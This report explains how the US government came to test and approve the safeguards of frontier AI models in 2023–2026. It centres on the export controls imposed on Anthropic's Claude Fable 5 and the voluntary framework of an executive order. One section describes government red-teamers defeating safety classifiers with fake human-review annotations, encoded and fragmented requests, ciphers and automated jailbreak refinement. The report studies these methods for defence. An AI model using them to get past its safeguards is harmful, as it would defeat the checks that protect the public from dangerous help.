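# Government approval of frontier AI safeguards and the line between voluntary and mandatory regulation

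## What are frontier AI safeguards, and what does it mean for a government to approve them?

Government approval of frontier AI safeguards means that public officials examine the measures that keep a highly capable AI model from giving dangerous help, then tell the developer whether, or on what terms, they accept the model's release. In the United States, the practice took shape in 2026, largely without a law written for it. The executive order behind the American arrangement calls it voluntary. But in the month the president signed that order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and lifted them after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made commitments. The word "voluntary" therefore doesn't settle how free a developer is to release a model without the government's agreement.

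### Frontier models and their dangerous abilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. In the US, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces a narrower class, the "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much of this will be made public. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model with alarming skill in biology but mediocre skill in hacking would fall outside the class.

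The worry in both fields is uplift, which means help with causing serious harm, beyond what a person could get from other sources such as a search engine. In its launch announcement for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models excel at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder can use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws to attack). The models can also carry out other stages of an attack, from scouting a network to moving between machines. This makes cyberattacks cheaper and opens them to people who lack the skill to mount them unaided. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the arrival of models that do this at scale, including one from OpenAI, changed the mind of an administration that had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day in office.

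The public evidence is thinner for biology. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model had no specific training for the task and still beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but shell assembly is the easiest such trait to predict, and predicting it well is far from enough to make a weapon.

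Both fields are dual use. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may type the same request, and the developer often can't tell from the text alone who sent it. Blocking every request related to hacking would stop the criminal from using the model to attack the hospital, but the engineer would also lose its help in defending against attacks.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. Developers use several at once, expecting each to fail sometimes but hoping that few attackers will get past them all. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Fable 5 is the example here because Anthropic has described its safeguards at some length.

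The innermost layer is refusal training, which is built into the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but an oddly framed request can sometimes get an answer that a plain one would not.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a model's requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a detector that uses very little computation screens all traffic based on the main model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. This design adds about 1% to the computation required. When a classifier intervenes in Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

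Much depends on where the developer draws the line. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which is also part of a professional security tester's job;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two groups. They also block a large share of the third on purpose, as a "safety margin", and some of the fourth by mistake. A wider margin catches more attackers but annoys more honest users. Developers can also change what the classifiers block after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, and later rewrote the biology rules to let harmless work through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains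 that the alternative to launching with the broad classifier was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Officials who test a model's safeguards in June may therefore have tested different safeguards from those running in August.

Monitoring detects misuse after it has happened. An Anthropic document from 2025 distinguishes classifiers that act during a conversation from stronger ones that search past conversations for signs of jailbreaks. Staff can then look for patterns of misuse across an account's history and restrict the account, which is too late to prevent the first harmful answer but can prevent later ones.

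Data retention is also a safeguard, because monitoring requires records. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the model through other companies' platforms. An attacker can spread a task over many requests that each look innocent, and only someone who has the whole series can detect it. Keeping this data reduces users' privacy. Anthropic committed not to train models on it, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

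The last layer is control over who gets which version of a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. The company planned a separate version for vetted biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. Vetting can establish who is asking and with what authority, which a classifier cannot do. The choice of who gets access may also involve the government. Under the executive order, developers may work with it to select "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a covered model early.

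### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have withheld only out of caution, so the user gains little. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Under the demanding standard in the company's 2025 document, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

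These grades come from a developer with an interest in how others apply them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, including the one that had led the government to restrict the model. There was no agreed scale that a third party could have used to settle the disagreement between Anthropic and the government.

Anthropic also holds that probably nobody can make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, and that developers should realistically aim to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that they notice them first. If that is right, a government that insists on a model with no jailbreaks will never approve one. Officials who approve a safeguard are accepting some remaining risk, whether or not they say so.

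### Six things a government may do

Suppose a company named Larkfield has built a frontier model named Heron. Officials interested in Heron's safeguards have six broad options, which differ most in what happens if Larkfield doesn't do what the officials want.

| Action | What it looks like | If Larkfield goes its own way |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Government scientists spend three weeks trying to get past Heron's safeguards. | Larkfield declines the test and releases Heron untested. |
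| Advise | The scientists suggest retraining Heron's classifier on a kind of request that it missed. | Larkfield ignores the suggestion. |
| Ask for a change or a delay | An official asks Larkfield to hold Heron back for a month while it repairs the classifier. | Larkfield releases Heron on the planned day and has an unhappy official to deal with. |
| Approve a release | An official tells Larkfield that the government is content for Heron to go to the public. | Releasing Heron without that word breaks no law, unless some other rule forbids the release. |
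| Require a licence | A statute forbids Larkfield to release Heron until an agency permits it. | Releasing Heron is unlawful. |
| Order a withdrawal | A week after launch, an agency with the legal power to do so orders Larkfield to cut off Heron's users. | Keeping Heron running is unlawful. |

Real cases blur these lines, partly because testing can mean two different things. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such a model shows what a person could do with it after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard they are to defeat. For that, testers need the model as the public will get it. Anthropic reported that CAISI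 did this second kind of testing for Fable 5, on both the old safeguards and the new.

Testing usually comes with advice. The same announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. A testing schedule can also include an implicit request for time. Under the executive order, the government could have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, and a company that grants the full period may have to plan its release around it.

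"Approve" is the most ambiguous of the six terms. Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations "following the US government's approval on June 26". Export controls still applied to the model that day, so the government was already using legal power against the company when it gave its approval. An official might also use the word for a model that no rule restricts, where it would mean only that the government does not object. "Withdrawal" is ambiguous too. The controls on Fable 5 barred access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone.

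### The American bodies involved

No single US agency does all six things. The main ones are these:

- The Commerce Department is the federal department for trade and industry, and it houses both the office that restricts exports and the centre that tests models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce, runs export controls and can require a licence before a technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign national inside the country.
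- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in Commerce's standards agency NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, has a director who decides where the threshold for a covered frontier model lies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and shares in designing the voluntary framework.
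- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy across the government and advises on both the threshold and the framework.

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page records.

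Different agencies therefore test models and have the power to block them. CAISI examines models under agreements that companies may decline to sign, while BIS can bar a transfer. The NSA handles the classified side, and in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) the law firm Ropes & Gray found it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models count. Authority has also been shifting towards the White House. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, after coordination problems with Commerce. The same month, the president put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

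### What "voluntary" and "mandatory" mean

Legally, a requirement is mandatory if a statute, regulation or lawful order imposes it and disobeying it has legal consequences. An arrangement is voluntary if a company can refuse to join, or can leave, without breaking any law. Licensing is the clearest example of a mandatory requirement, because the activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it.

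By that measure the executive order is voluntary, and its drafters took care to make it so. It describes what developers "would be able to" do, and under section 3(c) the section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had taken the same stance in 2025, when he promised while speaking about CAISI that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

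But section 5 of the order preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control. The government can therefore run a voluntary testing scheme while keeping a binding power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, discusses the two together and suggests that legislators consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' compliance with the order.

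Calling an approval process voluntary or mandatory may not show how much choice a developer has. Suppose an official asks Larkfield to delay a release by a month. No law requires Larkfield to agree, but it knows that a rival lost access to its customers for two and a half weeks after releasing without agreement. Larkfield may well wait. Lawyers would call that choice voluntary, though Larkfield's board might struggle to see how it differs from needing a licence. Conversely, a mandatory rule that nobody enforces can change less than a request from a powerful office. A definition alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a free choice from a forced one, in law or in practice.

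The terms of the American arrangement would help clarify what approval means, but they are secret. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the administration had agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but had not published it. Soon afterwards, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders have had to infer the terms from what the companies and the government have done since.

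## How did governments come to test models and safeguards before release?

Between July 2023 and June 2026, two American administrations used five instruments to learn about frontier models before their public release: a set of company promises, a reporting requirement, two rounds of testing agreements and an executive order. Only the reporting requirement legally bound the companies, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

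### Company promises in 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made the Biden administration the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do. Testers from inside and outside each company would check whether a model could help with biological weapons or with exploiting software flaws, which are still the main things officials test for. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with each other and with governments, but they did not promise to give governments the models themselves.

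The testing promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant better than GPT-4 or Claude 2, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. Eight more companies signed that September, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the White House reworded the scope when it announced them.

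Signing was voluntary, and the document set no penalty for companies that broke their commitments. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

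### The duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months later, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful dual-use models. Until officials agreed on a technical definition, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

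These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done to improve on those results. Section 4.2 allowed a company to release a model immediately after reporting its results, even if they were alarming.

Refusing to report carried more serious risks. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office that would later restrict Fable 5, proposed a rule to make the reports regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers above the threshold would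 have had to notify BIS each quarter of their plans for the next six months and then answer its follow-up questions. Another law firm's note, Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned that companies that didn't comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four months after BIS published its proposal. Model testing continued because it was based on separate agreements that the companies had signed.

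### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would collaborate with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. This went beyond what the companies had promised in 2023, since government scientists would now work directly with the models.

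Companies could also easily refuse testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, and other frontier developers stayed outside them without penalty. The terms for leaving and the notice required are not public because NIST refused to release the documents. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

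The new administration kept the arrangement but changed its purpose. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the institute's new name. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre kept its main task of testing models under voluntary agreements, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick also gave it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The centre would work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including BIS.

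### A test of safeguards, step by step

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work on Anthropic's safety classifiers by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. Both teams attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after the models' release.

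Anthropic gave the testers far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They received versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. One version answered everything it was asked. Comparing its answers with those from a protected model showed how much dangerous detail a jailbreak had extracted, since a model can appear to comply and still give a useless answer.

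The testers also got design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules, including which requests the classifiers should block. Perhaps most usefully, they could see the classifiers' scores in real time. With these, they could tell which rewordings of a request came closer to passing and keep revising in that direction, whereas an outsider learns only whether a request got through.

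The two teams found five kinds of weakness:

- **False annotations.** Text claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange could get it past the classifiers entirely. Anthropic patched this.
- **An encoded universal jailbreak.** The testers disguised harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that patching one exploit would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
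- **Ciphers and swapped characters.** Anthropic improved its detectors so that they could recognise a harmful request in disguise.
- **Fragments.** The testers broke a harmful string into pieces that looked harmless and scattered them through a longer text. This too produced universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic adjusted its filters.
- **Automated attacks.** The testers built a system that started from a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it had an effective universal one. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using the result to strengthen the classifiers.

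This evidently helped the testers find weaknesses. It is harder to say how well the classifiers would have withstood a criminal, who would have had neither the scores nor the design documents and would probably have needed much longer. Anthropic published no estimate of how long that would take and no count of failed attacks, and it mentioned no pass mark for release. The testers reported weaknesses and the company decided what to do about them, so this was testing and advice, as described in the previous section, and not approval.

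CAISI worked with OpenAI in the same period. OpenAI described a joint exercise in July 2025 to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, and called the exercise a preliminary step toward testing such systems.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The new terms supported testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's statement a year earlier had put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations only. Evaluators from elsewhere in government could also take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

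NIST did not name the models tested in CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, publish the results, or separate tests of capabilities from tests of safeguards. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, so many of the evaluations probably tested what models can do without safeguards, and perhaps few were of the kind that Anthropic described.

Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first returned an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department gave no reason. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the redirect suggested that the programme was still running.

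As before, a company that refused to sign faced no stated consequence. But the companies had begun to worry about what might replace the agreements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, cited sources at leading AI companies who said they were cooperating with a new White House effort to vet models. According to Axios, the labs recognised "the need to partner with the government to avoid more draconian steps". The mood at the White House and the labs had changed because of a model that Anthropic had declined to release.

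### Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In a few weeks of internal use, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. Mythos found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering and wrote many of the exploits for them.

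Anthropic decided against a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems first. It was also discussing the model with US officials.

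Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). At the time, Anthropic and the administration were in a legal fight. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose".

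The White House then began to influence who could use Mythos, before there was any order on the subject. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cited press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies on national security grounds, and called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the UK institute, but the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to it, so capability alone doesn't explain the treatment of Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access, after several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Trump signed the executive order the same day.

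### The draft Trump wouldn't sign

In early May the administration was considering options for the order that ranged from a formal government review of new models to a system that gave officials first access but no power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, leaned towards the stricter options. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said models should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it, so Hassett was describing a licence. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were arguing over which of them should do the testing.

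The compromise let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want "to get in the way of that lead".

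Sacks had two objections, according to press reports: voluntary reviews would slow releases and work as a licence in practice, and a later administration could easily make them compulsory. The first objection had merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but conceded that 90 days is a significant delay in a fast race, and that CAISI might not have the staff to keep up. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models within three months. But they also thought that dropping the order would leave the government to get its access through informal channels, on terms that officials set case by case.

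Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text, without a ceremony. Gizmodo had published the draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted, where the draft had named only the head of NIST. The shorter period partly addressed the complaint about delay. The order added nothing to address the worry that voluntary reviews would become compulsory, because the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement was already in the draft, word for word.

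### What the order provides

Section 3 of the signed order covers frontier models and addresses its commands to officials. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test for identifying these models and a framework for cooperating with their developers.

Section 3(a) of Trump's order covers the test, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities with a threshold that the NSA's director sets after consulting other officials. A company has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, because the threshold is secret and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Under Biden's order, a company could work out from its own computing records whether it had to report.

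A capability threshold is arguably a better guide to danger than one based on computing power, since a model can become much better at hacking without much more training. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for an attacker or a developer to tune a model to the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold evenly. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government use the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, contrasted the intelligence agencies with the FDA, whose rules go through public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

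Section 3(b) sets out the voluntary framework, under which developers may do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

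In the text printed by the Federal Register, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) both place the 30 days before release to other trusted partners, but O'Brien and others mistakenly described them as a period before public release.

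The difference can add weeks to a schedule. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, wants to give Heron to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. If it grants the full 30 days, the government gets Heron on 1 September, 75 days before the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the time between the partners' access and the public's. It also leaves open how to count the 30 days if a developer skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public.

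Section 3 also doesn't specify what should happen once officials have the model. They don't have to finish their tests within the 30 days or give the developer an answer, and the developer doesn't have to wait for one. The section contains nothing about safeguards. The benchmark measures what a model can do in cyber operations, but no clause requires a check that its classifiers work, sets a limit on jailbreaks, or assigns anyone to make those judgments. The kind of testing that CAISI and the UK institute did on Anthropic's classifiers still depended on the agreements with the companies.

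Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. On the day of the signing, the White House added on social media that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it, though critics doubted that the arrangement would stay voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks in participating developers' models.

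The disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials may do under section 3, and the order leaves their powers under other laws intact. Developers also can't sue to enforce the disclaimer, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that believed officials were treating the framework as a licence would have to rely on another law in court.

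## How did the US government come to approve the safeguards of Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order and more than seven weeks before officials had to finish the classified test and the voluntary framework. The government had nevertheless told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped the release with export controls, a power separate from the order. On 30 June, he announced that his department had approved the model.

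### Testing before the launch

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards before its public release. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak. ITPro quoted the company as saying that one part of this work, an external bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find), produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

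It is less certain whether officials cleared the release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said that the company had tested the model with the government and received its approval to deploy it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned date several times and the government did not object. Anthropic may have taken the lack of objection as approval, even though officials had not committed to anything by staying silent. The weaker claim is probably safer to believe, because Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions the joint testing but no approval, which would have been one of the company's best arguments that day.

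Officials were divided too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic over who was getting the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to.

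### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found prompts that got past the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

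The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

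Sacks and the source could both be right. Anthropic may have declined to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of users within 90 minutes but been willing to repair it. The repair did not reach users until July.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations and relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a legal basis that lawyers soon disputed.

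His stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

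Who made the decision, and on what evidence, is only partly known. Trump signed off on blocking access, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to sign off.

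### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter left Americans in the United States free to use Fable 5. The export rules define a "foreign person" as any individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A French student in Ohio counts as foreign, as does a British company's New York office.

Anthropic was already keeping the model from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, and could presumably have blocked users in other countries similarly. But a US internet address doesn't reveal a user's nationality, and because the order took effect immediately, the company had no time to build a reliable check. Any answer to an unidentified user could have been an unlicensed export, subject to criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

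The rule also covered Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on the model could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The affected employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 on 26 June.

Lutnick may not have intended a worldwide shutdown, and the wording of his order did not require one. But by Anthropic's account, officials had phoned the company that afternoon and asked it to take both models down altogether. Anthropic did not do so after the call, but the order's licence requirement led it to shut both models down worldwide.

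### Eighteen days of talks

Amodei spent the weekend trying to persuade officials to reverse the decision. By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Sacks wrote online that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

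The technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside specialists considered impossible. On Thursday 18 June, a source said that Anthropic had given Lutnick a proposal for closer cooperation and faster handling of security risks, according to a newswire report carried by GMT8 Press (2026). Politico reported the same day that the two sides were also discussing a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. The talks had begun to shift from whether Anthropic could make Fable 5's safeguards impossible to bypass to how it would respond when someone bypassed them.

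Anthropic also changed who dealt with the government. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

Lutnick addressed his second letter, dated Friday 26 June, to Brown. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according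 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

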